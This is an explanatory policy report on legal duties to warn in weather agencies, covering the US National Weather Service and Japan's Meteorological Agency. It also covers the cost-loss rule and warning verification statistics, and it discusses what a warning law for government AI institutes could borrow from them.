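# Legal duties to warn in weather, health and financial-stability agencies, and what an AI warning law could take from them

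## What a legal duty to warn consists of

A legal duty to warn requires a named body to tell someone about a danger when a stated condition is met. Governments have placed duties of varying strength on bodies that watch for storms, epidemics, contaminated water and financial crises. These bodies have instruments or records that the people at risk lack, and a duty removes their choice about whether to share what they find. Governments now also run bodies that watch for dangers from advanced artificial intelligence, which raises the question of whether any law would oblige them to tell anyone if they saw a serious danger.

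A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. An AI institute is a government body that tests and studies such models. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. It has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column in Mint. The American institute also dates from 2023 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and receives $10 million a year.

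An institute of this kind can learn of a danger before the public does. The British one had early access to Mythos, a model Anthropic developed and at first restricted the release of because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Such access depends on goodwill, because developers deal with the institute voluntarily and it has no statutory power, as Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in a report described in ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

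In November 2026 the institute warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. The institute published the letter because he asked it to. 10 Downing Street's official announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, mentions no law that required the institute to write the letter, or the Prime Minister to publish or answer it.

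### Duty, power and function

Laws and founding documents can give a public body a duty, a power or a general function, which differ in how strongly they bind it. A duty requires the body to act. Section 5 of the Local Government and Housing Act 1989, for example, requires an English council to appoint a monitoring officer. A power permits the body to act but does not require it to. A Victorian statute made it "lawful" for a bishop to open an inquiry into a complaint against a clergyman, but he could decline. A general function states what the body is for. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the institute the aim of ensuring that Britain and the world are "not caught off guard" by progress in AI.

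An agency with a duty to warn breaks the law if the condition arises and it tells nobody, whereas an agency with only a power to warn that stays silent has made a decision that others may think foolish. An aim such as not being caught off guard is so broad that nobody could identify the day on which the institute failed to meet it.

A legal duty can be worded so loosely that it is hard to tell whether it has been met. Local Government Lawyer's *Local Government Reorganisation 2026* contrasts the plain "must" about monitoring officers with the "general duty" of library authorities under the Public Libraries and Museums Act 1964. That Act requires a "comprehensive and efficient" service, and a council and its critics can disagree for years about whether a service meets that standard. A law that required an agency to "keep the public informed of significant risks" would have the same weakness.

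Courts sometimes do the reverse and read a permission as an obligation. In *Julius v Lord Bishop of Oxford and Another* (1880), the House of Lords held that the words "it shall be lawful" conferred a power and no duty. Lord Cairns added, however, that the nature of the act, its purpose, the conditions for it or the position of the people it benefits may "couple the power with a duty". He had in mind, among other things, powers that an officer holds for the benefit of people whom the statute specifically identifies. *On equating ‘mays’ with ‘musts’*, a study of South African case law, finds that the older factors still matter to that country's Constitutional Court. On Lord Cairns's reasoning, a court could plausibly read a duty into a power to warn the residents below a particular dam. It seems unlikely to do so for a power to warn the public about AI, because that power singles out nobody.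 A legislature that wants an obligation would therefore do better to write "must".

### Six parts of a duty

A workable rule needs more than the words "must warn". Its drafters have to settle six matters, and a law can specify one exactly while leaving another vague or unaddressed.

The trigger is the condition that brings the duty into effect. The addressee is the person or body that must receive the warning, which might be a minister, a legislature, a company, another agency or the population of a district. The choice of addressee matters because a warning is useless to someone who cannot act on it. The deadline is the time allowed for giving the warning, counted either from when the trigger occurs or from when the body with the duty learns of it. For a hidden danger, those can be months apart. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has a similar deadline, but for reporting attacks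 that have already happened. According to 10 Downing Street, it requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours.

Whether a warning is published is a separate question from who receives it, since a warning sent to one official can be kept secret or posted on a website the same day. There are good reasons for secrecy. A notice that a bank is weak can start a run on it, and a description of a software flaw can help an attacker before the owner has fixed it. AI institutes have a further reason, because they learn much of what they know in confidence. Staff at the British institute work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. If a law doesn't cover publication, whoever holds the warning decides whether to publish it.

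A duty to respond binds the recipient of a warning. In its weakest form, the recipient must acknowledge the warning. In a stronger form, "act or explain", the recipient must follow a recommendation or give reasons for not doing so. In the strongest form, the warning body can issue an order. Without any such duty, a warning is only advice, as it is in the United States, where nobody in the federal government or at the frontier AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the AI institute, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it in July 2026.

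The last part is accountability, which covers the consequences when the body fails to warn or issues a false alarm. Parliament may question the body's head, a minister may dismiss him, victims may sue, or a prosecutor may bring charges. The prospect of these consequences also affects an official's decision whether to warn.

The November letter had an addressee, and the Prime Minister chose to make the letter public. The official announcement mentions no trigger, deadline, duty to respond or penalty.

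### Numbers and judgement

Some triggers are numerical thresholds set by the law or by the agency under it, and the duty begins when a measurement, such as a temperature, a wind speed or the concentration of a chemical in water, crosses the threshold. Other triggers, such as "a serious risk to public health", require somebody to weigh the evidence and decide whether the words fit.

A numerical trigger makes a failure to warn easy to prove. Anyone with the measurements can see that the value crossed the threshold on Tuesday and that the agency issued no warning before Friday. When the trigger is a judgement, an agency that issued no warning can answer that in its view the condition had not arisen, and its critics must then show that this view was unreasonable, which is much harder. But a numerical trigger covers only dangers that somebody foresaw and knows how to measure. A new kind of danger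 can stay below every threshold, and officials may come to treat anything below a threshold as safe. A trigger based on judgement can cover unforeseen dangers, but it leaves the most important decision to the agency that the law is meant to bind.

A warning trigger based on a forecast needs two thresholds, one for how severe the event must be and one for how probable it must be before anyone acts. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on predicting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, treats these separately. Its method produces many versions of the coming hours and counts the share in which the rain reaches a chosen rate. If 15 of 50 versions reach it, the probability is 30%. A statute that requires a warning when rain is "likely to exceed 50 millimetres an hour" gives a number for severity but specifies the probability only as "likely".

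### Misses and false alarms

Any organization that issues warnings will make two kinds of mistakes: misses, when a harmful event happens without a warning, and false alarms, when no event follows a warning. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* puts both in a grid for floods, along with the two correct outcomes, which are hits (a warning and a flood) and correct negatives (no warning and no flood). The invented figures below cover the same four outcomes for an agency that decides once a day, for 1,000 days, whether to warn.

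| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30 hits | 70 false alarms | 100 |
| No warning | 10 misses | 890 correct negatives | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The probability of detection is the share of events with a prior warning. It equals hits divided by the sum of hits and misses, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by an event, calculated as false alarms divided by all warnings (University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, 2018). Here it is 70 out of 100, or 70%.

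The false alarm *rate* is easily confused with the false alarm ratio. The rate divides the same 70 false alarms by the 960 days without an event, as the Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts* explains, and comes to about 7%. An agency and its critics could quote 7% and 70% for the same record and both be right. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide to rare dangers. This agency was correct on 920 of 1,000 days, or 92%, yet an agency that never warned would score 96% while missing all 40 events. For that reason, the Developmental Testbed Center recommends the probability of detection for rare events such as tornadoes, since it falls towards zero as misses increase.

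Unless its forecasts improve, an agency can miss fewer events only by issuing more false alarms, and vice versa. If it warned every day, it would detect every event, but 96% of its warnings would be false. It therefore needs a way to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss.

### The cost-loss rule

The usual answer comes from comparing two sums of money. Suppose that protection against an event costs C, that an event without protection causes a loss of L, and that protection prevents the whole of that loss. Let p be the probability of the event. Someone who protects pays C whatever happens. Someone who does not protect loses L with probability p, an average loss of p × L. Protection is the cheaper course when

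C < p × L, which is the same as p > C/L.

Under the cost-loss rule, issuing a warning, or acting on one, is justified when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss that protection would prevent. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, credits the cost-loss model to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977).

If protection costs 2 million and prevents a loss of 50 million, C/L is 2/50, or 4%, so the agency should warn when the probability of the event is above 4%. At a probability of 10%, the average loss without protection is 5 million, so it is worth spending 2 million to avoid it. At 2%, the average loss is 1 million, which is less than the cost of protection.

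At a threshold of 4%, protection costs as much as the losses it prevents. If an agency gives 100 warnings at exactly that probability, the 100 rounds of protection cost 200 million, and so would the four disasters they prevent. The other 96 warnings will be false, which is why the threshold strikes many people as absurdly low. But it is within the usual range for severe weather, where *GenCast* concentrates on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 because those are more typical in practice. An agency that follows the rule for a rare and very costly danger will often be wrong in public, so a high false alarm ratio does not prove that it is doing its job badly.

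The rule also gives the total cost of an agency's warning record. The formula in *MW-Nowcast* counts a cost of C for every warning, true or false, and L for every miss. For the agency in the table, 100 warnings at 2 million and 10 misses at 50 million come to 700 million. Without forecasts, people could protect themselves every day or never, and either would cost 2,000 million. With perfect foresight, they would protect themselves only on the 40 days that needed it, at a cost of 80 million. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020), which applies the method to heat warnings, defines a forecast's value as the saving it achieves divided by the saving from perfect foresight. The agency's forecasts save 1,300 million out of a possible 1,920 million, so their value is about 68%.

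If the agency lowers its threshold, it catches five more events but gives 100 more false alarms. Its false alarm ratio rises from 70% to 83%, while the total cost falls from 700 to 660 million. A law that punished the agency for the higher ratio would therefore punish it for a change that reduced the total cost.

The arithmetic depends on conditions that do not always hold. The probability has to be calibrated, so that events given a 4% chance happen about 4% of the time. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) bases the simple comparison on a "perfectly calibrated" forecast, and does not use the resulting threshold as an operating rule for its own model. C and L, which are the recipient's own cost and loss, must also be known at least roughly. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a 10% chance of rain, on which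 only users with a cost-loss ratio below 10% should act. A factory that must spend 10 million to prevent the same loss of 50 million should wait for a 20% chance, while its neighbour should act at 4%. No single public threshold suits both, which is a reason to publish the probability along with the warning, or to address the warning to someone whose costs the agency knows.

### Blame

The rule describes what is best for the people at risk, but the official who decides also has a career to consider. Let f be the blame she suffers for a false alarm and m the blame for a miss. Her expected blame is (1 − p) × f if she warns and p × m if she stays silent, so warning is better for her career when p exceeds f/(f + m).

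If both errors bring equal blame, she will wait until the probability passes 50%. At 30% she will say nothing, although the average loss is 15 million and protection costs 2 million. She will use the 4% threshold only if a miss hurts her 24 times as much as a false alarm. The real costs have the same ratio, because a needless warning wastes 2 million and a miss costs 48 million more than protection would have. Too much blame for misses will make her warn too often. If a miss brings prosecution and a false alarm brings a few complaints, making the ratio 199 to 1, she will warn at anything above 0.5%, and people will spend 2 million to avoid an average loss of as little as 250,000.

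Even a well-chosen ratio suits only one danger at a time. C/L varies with the event and the recipient, but the blame an official faces tends to stay the same. An official who protects herself from blame will therefore apply a single threshold to dangers that need very different ones.

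## The US National Weather Service: a general duty with thresholds set by the agency

The National Weather Service, part of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), forecasts the weather and warns the public of danger. It issues about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*. Its duty to warn goes back to one long sentence that Congress enacted in 1890. That sentence contains no threshold, deadline or penalty, and the agency has written the thresholds itself.

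### The statute

That sentence is now section 313 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce "shall have charge of" weather forecasting, "the issue of storm warnings" and several nineteenth-century tasks, such as running sea-coast telegraph lines and reporting rainfall for "the cotton interests". The Secretary has delegated these functions to NOAA.

The word "shall" makes this a duty, and the section is headed "Duties of Secretary of Commerce", but it works much more like a general function. The Secretary has charge of storm warnings, but the section doesn't specify which storms require one, and it supplies almost none of the six parts of a workable rule. It has no trigger or deadline, and the closest it comes to naming an addressee is the phrase "for the benefit of agriculture, commerce, and navigation". Nobody has to respond to a warning, and there is no consequence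 for an official who fails to give one. A Secretary who abolished storm warnings would plainly break the law, but one whose forecasters missed a particular tornado probably would not, because the section gives no way to tell that this tornado required a warning.

Congress has been more exact about the agency's buildings and equipment than about when it must issue warnings. The notes to section 313 in the U.S. Code's *Duties of Secretary of Commerce* (2024) include the Weather Service Modernization Act of 1992, which forbids the Secretary to close, automate or relocate a field office without first certifying that there will be no "degradation of service". The Act defines that phrase to include any reduction in existing radar coverage at 10,000 feet. The Secretary must publish the proposed certification and give the public 60 days to comment. Congress could be more exact here because radar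 coverage can be measured, whereas few legislators could specify in advance which weather conditions require a warning.

### Thresholds in the agency's own directives

The National Weather Service's *WFO Severe Weather Products Specification* (2023), an internal directive, sets the thresholds for the agency's 122 local weather forecast offices (WFOs). Under this directive, an office should issue a severe thunderstorm warning when radar, satellite images or reliable reports indicate winds of at least 58 miles an hour or hail at least one inch across. Tornado warnings have no numerical threshold, and offices should issue one when radar or reliable reports indicate that a tornado has formed or is developing.

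The directive says that offices "will" write their warnings with a particular computer program and "will" follow a set format, but it uses the weaker "should" for the decision to warn. Forecasters therefore keep some discretion over whether to issue a warning.

The directive also sets no probability threshold. Like the rain statute imagined earlier, it specifies how strong the wind must be but not how sure a forecaster must be that it will blow. A forecaster who suspects that a thunderstorm could produce a tornado, but isn't confident enough to issue a tornado warning, can add a "tornado possible" line to a thunderstorm warning. The directive leaves her to decide how much confidence a tornado warning requires, so two forecasters could reach opposite decisions from the same radar image and both be following it.

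The agency relies on procedure for its most serious alert, the tornado emergency. A severe threat to life and catastrophic damage must both be imminent or under way, and the office needs either a confirmed sighting or strong radar evidence of a damaging tornado. The shift leader must agree, and the decision should "never be a single forecaster's choice". Requiring several people to agree is a sensible check on a judgement that can't be reduced to a number, but it takes time, and there is little of it when a tornado is on the ground.

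The National Weather Service can change its warning criteria without asking Congress. It adopted the one-inch hail criterion in the April 2010 revision of its *WFO Severe Weather Products Specification*. In January 2023 it added two higher grades of thunderstorm warning, "considerable" and "destructive". The "destructive" grade applies to winds of at least 80 miles an hour or hail at least the size of a baseball. The official who signs the directive, the director of the Analyze, Forecast and Support Office, is several levels below the Secretary, who holds the statutory duty.

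A good argument for this arrangement is that meteorologists know more about hail than legislators do and can correct a poor threshold in months. The drawback is that the agency under the duty also decides when the duty applies. If critics complain of too many warnings, the agency can raise the threshold and its record will appear to improve. The 1890 statute would not stop it, since any threshold is consistent with having "charge" of storm warnings. A legislature that copied section 313 for some other danger would therefore get very little from the text itself. The American system works because a professional agency has long written rules for itself and published them.

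### How the agency scores its tornado warnings

The Government Performance and Results Act, a general law on federal management, requires NOAA to report its performance every year. NOAA reports three measures for tornadoes. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) examined these measures for the Commerce Department's inspector general, using data up to 2022.

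| Measure | How the agency calculates it | Goal | Record since fiscal year 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | Share of each tornado's track that lay inside a warning in force at the time, averaged over all tornadoes | At least 72% | Consistently missed |
| Lead time | Minutes between the warning and the tornado's arrival at each point of its track, averaged | At least 13 minutes | Consistently missed |
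| False alarm ratio | Share of warnings that no tornado followed | At most 71% | Met in 9 of 12 years |

Under the last goal, the agency counts a year as a success even if about seven out of ten tornado warnings are false, which may surprise people who don't work with rare events. At 2,900 warnings a year, that would be about 2,060 false alarms.

The first two measures depend on a method that the agency adopted in October 2007, when it stopped warning whole counties and began to draw a warning area around the storm's likely path. The method divides each tornado into one-minute segments and scores them separately. Bewley and colleagues give the example of a tornado near Dallas and Fort Worth on 13 December 2022, which stayed on the ground for 16 minutes. The warning came 7 minutes after it touched down, so anyone in its path at the start had no warning, yet the official lead time is 2.65 minutes.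 That figure can be reconstructed by counting the one-minute marks, of which there are 17 including both ends. The seven marks before the warning and the one at the moment it was issued score zero. The remaining nine score from 1 to 9, because the people there had that many minutes to prepare. The scores total 45, which divided by 17 gives 2.65.

This measure fairly describes what an average point on the track experienced, but NOAA was describing a different one to the public. Its public dashboard and every budget submission to Congress since fiscal year 2008 defined lead time as the time between the warning and the tornado, as the agency had before the change. Under that definition, the Dallas tornado had a lead time of zero. Bewley and colleagues found that the new method raised the reported average since 2017 by 12%, or 0.85 minutes, which implies a lead time of roughly 7 minutes under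 the old definition and 8 under the new, against the goal of 13. The new method also adds about 30 seconds to the lead time of a fully warned tornado for each extra minute it spends on the ground, whatever the forecaster does.

The scoring also makes the agency look worse than it is by counting weak and strong tornadoes equally. Meteorologists grade tornadoes by their damage on the Enhanced Fujita scale, from EF0 to EF5, and 97% are rated EF0 to EF2. Only about 44 of some 1,400 a year reach EF3 or above, but these cause the most damage and deaths. For this group the agency has met its lead-time goal since 2008. It misses the official goal because it gives too little notice of the weaker tornadoes, which dominate the average. *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* (Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway, 2024) makes the same criticism from within the profession, that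 the goals stay the same however strong the tornado is. The cost-loss rule supports this criticism, because a missed warning causes far greater losses when the tornado can flatten a town. A score that counts every tornado equally therefore cannot show whether the agency is preventing the worst losses.

All three measures also varied widely between offices from 2017 to 2022, even among places with similar numbers of tornadoes. Bewley and colleagues could not identify the cause but thought experience, training and staffing might contribute. Some variation is to be expected, because the trigger leaves so much to the forecaster's judgment.

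The Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Act of 2017 created a programme to reduce deaths and losses from tornadoes, partly by predicting them more than an hour ahead, which is over seven times the present lead time. NOAA sent Congress a plan in 2019. According to Bewley and colleagues, the plan had no dedicated money, and six of its ten short-term activities were still incomplete in August 2024. The gap between the goal and the present lead time suggests that a statutory goal achieves little without a budget.

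### False alarms after 2011

Since 2011 the agency has mostly met its goal for false alarms while missing its goals for detection and lead time, and this looks like a choice. After a run of tornadoes that spring, including the one that hit Joplin, Missouri, the probability of detection and the lead time both fell, while the false alarm ratio improved slightly. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause from their own interviews. They cite *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018), which compiled the record from 1986 to 2016. The pattern fits forecasters demanding stronger evidence before they warned, in order to reduce false alarms. They issued fewer warnings, and more tornadoes struck without a warning.

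Forecasters across the country seem to have read "radar indication" more strictly, although the wording stayed the same and no directive announced a new threshold. This is a weakness of any trigger based on judgement, because its meaning can change substantially without anyone formally approving the change.

Whether the move was a mistake depends on how people respond to false alarms. The usual argument for cutting false alarms is that people who hear too many of them stop taking shelter. The simple cost-loss rule leaves this out because it assumes that everyone who receives a warning acts on it. In the invented example of the previous section, the agency saved 40 million by lowering its threshold. That whole gain disappears if the extra false alarms lead about 3% of people to ignore every warning from then on, because those people save the cost of protection but suffer the full loss in all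 35 events that the agency now detects.

So the agency needs to know how the public responds to its warnings, but Bewley and colleagues found that it had no data on this. The Weather Service was planning a survey, but only of what it calls core partners, mainly emergency managers and other officials, and the proposed questions would not have measured what ordinary people do. If forecasters did raise their threshold after 2011 to protect the public's trust, they had no data showing whether it was working. The records do show the drawbacks, which were more missed tornadoes and shorter notice.

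The evaluators also asked NOAA to track deaths and economic losses. NOAA agreed only in part. It replied that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone and half of the deadly ones kill a single person, so the figures swing from year to year for reasons unrelated to warnings. It said most of the economic loss is damage to buildings, which can't be moved when a warning is issued, and that it has no power to make anyone build a storm shelter. These are fair objections to judging forecasters on one year's deaths, but weaker reasons for not collecting the figures over a decade. NOAA did offer to test a measure of deaths internally.

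### Who holds the agency to account

Because the agency missed two goals for more than ten years, it received an unfavourable evaluation and six recommendations, and had 60 days to produce an action plan. Such publicity is the main sanction it faces for poor warnings.

A lawsuit would be a heavier consequence for failing to warn, but the wording of the rules makes it hard to bring one. Under the discretionary function exception, nobody can sue the US government for harm caused by policy judgements that the law leaves to its officials. A directive that says offices "should" warn, without specifying how confident the forecaster must be, leaves a good deal to judgement. This flexibility helps forecasters do their job, but a plaintiff would probably have a weaker case than under a rule that an office must warn whenever a river gauge passes 10 feet.

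Section 313 does not protect forecasters from political pressure either. It puts the Secretary, a member of the President's cabinet, in charge of storm warnings, and no clause reserves the decision to meteorologists. The 1992 Act makes it difficult for a Secretary to close a forecast office, but it does not address pressure from a Secretary who dislikes a forecast.

### The Texas flood of July 2025

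In the early hours of 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River in central Texas rose very fast and killed at least 135 people, 117 of them in Kerr County, including 37 children. Members of Congress asked for an inquiry, and the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General published the resulting *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* in April 2026.

The local forecast office, which covers Austin and San Antonio, issued a flood watch at 1:18 p.m. on 3 July and extended it that evening. A watch means flooding is possible but not certain. It went out on weather radio but not to mobile phones. At 12:56 a.m. on 4 July, one of the office's meteorologists wrote on its messaging platform that merging storms in central Kerr County made it "an area to watch for potential flash flooding", as The Kerr County Lead's *The monster in the canyon* (2026) reported. The office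 issued the first warning eighteen minutes later.

| Time on 4 July | Alert | Sent to phones |
|---|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | Flash flood warning for central Kerr County, including Hunt | Yes |
| 3:19 a.m. | River flood warning for Hunt | No |
| 3:33 a.m. | River flood warning for Kerrville, moderate flooding | No |
| 3:35 a.m. | Flash flood warning extended | Yes |
| 4:03 a.m. | Flash flood emergency for the Hunt area | Yes |
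| 4:46 a.m. | Kerrville river forecast raised to major flooding | No |
| 5:34 a.m. | Flash flood emergency from Hunt through Kerrville | Yes |

At Hunt, a few miles downstream of a girls' summer camp called Camp Mystic, the river reached flood stage at about 3 a.m. and peaked at 37.52 feet at 5:10. The first warning had come 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage there, well over the agency's goal of 65 minutes for flash floods. At Kerrville, 9.5 miles further downstream, the river reached flood stage at about 6 a.m. The town's first phone alert had gone out 26 minutes earlier, at 5:34.

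The office had seen the danger to Kerrville long before that. Its river flood warning at 3:33 a.m. came 147 minutes before the flood, and the upgrade to "major" came 74 minutes before. Either lead time would have beaten the goal. The forecast was right and issued promptly, but the alerting system does not send river flood warnings to phones, television or weather radio. They go out by other routes, such as social media and alerts that people have subscribed to, and few residents would have been looking at those at that hour.

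The lowest grade of flash flood warning does not reach phones, so the office had already chosen to mark all its flash flood warnings as "considerable" or "catastrophic", the two grades that do. This is why the 1:14 warning reached phones. The choice is reasonable in country that floods often, but when an office labels every warning this way, people can't tell from the label that a particular night is worse than usual.

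The wording of the phone messages was also less helpful than it could have been. From 3:35 the full text of the warning advised people to move to higher ground, but the short version on their phones left that out. It described the situation as life-threatening and told people not to travel unless fleeing a flood or under an evacuation order. The phone versions sent at 4:03 and 5:34 repeated the travel instruction, while the full texts urged people in capital letters to seek higher ground.

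Forecasters also tried to reach the county directly. Staff told the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General that they began calling at about 3:38 a.m. They reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 and the county's emergency management coordinator at 6:19, more than an hour after the peak at Hunt. The forecast office had emailed all of its roughly 1,970 contacts about the heavy rain the previous afternoon and evening and again at 2:45 a.m. It also posted updates on its messaging platform, where some Kerr County officials had no account. Section 313 does not require a county to answer calls, read emails or evacuate anyone.

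The unanswered calls also left the forecasters with less information, since a warning agency often depends on reports from the people it is trying to warn. There is no river gauge upstream of Hunt on the South Fork of the Guadalupe, where Camp Mystic stands, so the forecasters wanted somebody on the ground to tell them what the river was doing. When they couldn't reach anyone, they relied on radar and rain gauges, and declared the emergency at 4:03 on that evidence.

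The inspector general and NOAA disagreed about how to judge that night's warnings. NOAA objected that the 65-minute goal is an average for all flash flood warnings and was never meant for a single event. It pointed out that the office had averaged 99 minutes across 43 flash floods between 2 and 6 July. The inspector general answered that such an average hides differences between communities. Hunt had 106 minutes of warning and Kerrville had 26, but their mean of 66 minutes would meet the goal. NOAA is right that one flood cannot show how good an office is, but an average does not show how much warning residents of a particular community received.

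The inspector general reviewed what the Weather Service did, but did not judge whether its lead times were good enough or examine state or local failures. Scripps News's *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* went further, presenting the review as evidence of a breakdown in communication with local officials. The Kerr County Lead reported that the meteorologists' account of the storm did not come up in 15 hours of legislative testimony in the spring of 2026.

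The members of Congress who asked for the review had been worried about staffing, but the evidence on it comes mostly from the staff themselves. Six of the forecast office's 27 posts were vacant, three of them because employees had accepted incentives to leave in the spring of 2025. Two lead meteorologists were on duty between 2 and 7 a.m. Both told the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General that this had been enough, and the office's staff said that the vacancies had not affected their warnings. They may well be right, given the 1:14 warning, but people rarely volunteer that they were overstretched on the night of a disaster. The agency had also not assessed the risks of the vacancies.

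One of the empty posts was warning coordination meteorologist, whose job is to prepare local officials for emergencies and make sure the office can reach them. The 2017 Act requires the agency's director to designate at least one at every forecast office, though other staff may take on some of the duties. This is one of the few precise obligations Congress has placed on the Weather Service's warning work. The post was vacant from May to November 2025, and the inspector general recorded the vacancy without calling it a breach.

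## Japan's Meteorological Agency: emergency warnings and a duty to pass them on

The Japan Meteorological Agency (気象庁) forecasts the weather and watches for tsunamis, volcanic eruptions and earthquake shaking. Under Japanese law, it must warn of these dangers, and almost everyone else is forbidden to do so. Unlike the US statute of 1890, the law also requires certain officials and a broadcaster to pass the warnings on. The floods of July 2018, which killed more than 200 people, tested how much such duties help.

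### The ordinary duty and the emergency duty

Article 13 of the *Meteorological Service Act* (1952) sets out the agency's main duty. In Japanese Law Translation's English version, which includes the latest amendments, the agency "must give suitable forecasts and warnings" about the weather, earthquake shaking, tsunamis, storm surges, high waves and floods. For other dangers in rivers and seas, it "may" issue them but does not have to. The Act defines a warning as a forecast that a serious disaster may occur, but leaves the agency to decide what is serious and what is suitable.

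The agency's head also has a narrower duty to report to one person, the Prime Minister. If he finds a risk of a large earthquake in certain designated areas, he must report it immediately, and report again whenever the situation changes.

In 2013 the Japanese parliament added a higher grade, the emergency warning. The agency's outline of the bill, *気象業務法及び国土交通省設置法の一部を改正する法律案* (気象庁), cites the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami and the heavy rain of Typhoon No. 12 that year as reasons for the change. Local governments had also asked for clearer information.

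Under the new Article 13-2, the agency must issue an emergency warning when conditions meet criteria it has designated as showing a significant likelihood of catastrophe. The Act contains no figures. In the agency's *Relationships between criteria and indices*, the criterion for heavy rain is an intensity "observed only once every few decades". The trigger therefore depends on the place, since rain that is ordinary in one district may be extraordinary in another, where the drains and slopes have never been exposed to it. For earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanoes, the agency kept the existing names and reclassified the gravest warnings as emergency warnings.

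Before setting these criteria, the agency must ask the governors of the prefectures concerned for their opinions, and each governor must ask the mayors. The agency must then publish the criteria without delay, and any later change requires the same steps. The duty to consult took effect on 31 May 2013, up to three months before the warnings did, according to 気象庁's *気象業務法及び国土交通省設置法の一部を改正する法律の公布* (2013). The agency may reject the opinions it receives, but it cannot formally raise the threshold without telling the officials who would have to deal with the consequences.

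### From the agency to the resident

When a large river is about to overflow, the agency may ask the land minister or the governor, depending on the river, about water levels and damaged embankments, and the official asked must answer. If the criteria are met, the agency must issue a flood emergency warning and immediately notify the bodies named in a cabinet order. 気象庁's *「気象業務法及び水防法の一部を改正する法律の施行期日を定める政令案」及び「気象業務法施行令の一部を改正する政令案」を閣議決定* (2026) lists them as the national fire and disaster agency, the prefectures, two regional telephone companies and NHK, the public broadcaster.

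The prefecture must immediately notify the mayors of the warning, and each mayor must immediately take measures to inform residents and public offices. The fire agency and the telephone companies must also try to reach the mayors, which gives the warning other routes if the prefecture fails to pass it on. NHK must broadcast the warning immediately, so residents can hear it even if their mayor does nothing.

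Some of these links are strict duties, while others are duties of effort, which a body can fulfil by trying, even if it fails. The 2013 amendment made two of the duties of effort strict for emergency warnings.

| Link | Ordinary warning | Emergency warning |
|---|---|---|
| Agency to the bodies named by cabinet order | Strict | Strict |
| Prefecture to mayors | Effort | Strict |
| Police, fire agency and telephone companies to mayors | Effort | Effort |
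| Mayor to residents | Effort | Strict |
| NHK to the public | Strict | Strict |

The Act uses the word "immediately" throughout but never specifies a number of minutes, and it doesn't require recipients to confirm that the message arrived. It sets no penalty for an agency, governor, mayor or broadcaster that fails to pass a warning on. However, anyone who destroys one of the agency's outdoor instruments without good reason can go to prison for three years.

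The Act requires the mayor to relay the warning. The mayor decides separately whether to tell people to evacuate, and residents are free to ignore both the warning and any instruction to evacuate.

### One official voice

Under Article 23, only the agency may issue warnings of these dangers, unless a cabinet order makes an exception. The maximum fine for breaking this rule is 500,000 yen. Licensed private companies may publish forecasts, but they may give forecasts of floods, tsunamis, landslides and volcanic eruptions only to customers to whom they have explained the forecasts' limits. They must also take measures to keep these forecasts from everyone else.

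The government defends this monopoly by pointing to false alerts. In *気象業務法及び水防法の一部改正について*, the agency (気象庁) and the land ministry describe unlicensed operators, some of them foreign, whose services notified users of warnings the agency had never issued. Weathernews (2026) also reports false emergency warnings, though as a private forecasting company it stands to gain when the government shuts out unlicensed rivals. A single source also makes warnings easier to obey, because conflicting warnings give people a reason to wait.

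The main objection is that there is no lawful way to correct the agency's errors publicly. The agency found one such error in its review of the July 2018 floods, *検証結果と課題について*. Water from the Aki River in Kochi entered one district at about 2 a.m. The agency's online map had predicted 20 minutes earlier that the river would pass the threshold for a flood warning, but the river did not pass it until 2:40, after the flooding had begun. The agency concluded that it should consider a lower threshold. It had already revised its tsunami warnings after 2011, as its *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) describes.

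When only one agency can issue public warnings, there is also only one public threshold, which cannot suit recipients with different costs and losses. Licensed companies can partly meet their customers' different needs, but a company that expects a flood is not allowed to warn a customer's neighbours. The argument for exclusivity is therefore stronger for the official label than for the forecasts. People need to know which alerts come from the government, and a protected name would make that clear without keeping a flood forecast from the public.

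### The floods of July 2018

Between 28 June and 8 July 2018, record rain fell across western Japan, with more than 1,800 millimetres in parts of Shikoku. The agency issued heavy-rain emergency warnings in 11 prefectures, the most since the system began. By early November the authorities had counted 224 dead and eight missing, according to *平成30年7月豪雨を踏まえた水害・土砂災害からの避難のあり方について* (2018), a report by a working group of the government's Central Disaster Management Council (中央防災会議). No rain disaster had killed more than 100 people in Japan since 1983. The toll later rose. Okayama Prefecture's count went from 61 to 86 by March 2020, when the prefecture published its *平成30年７月豪雨災害記録誌* (2020).

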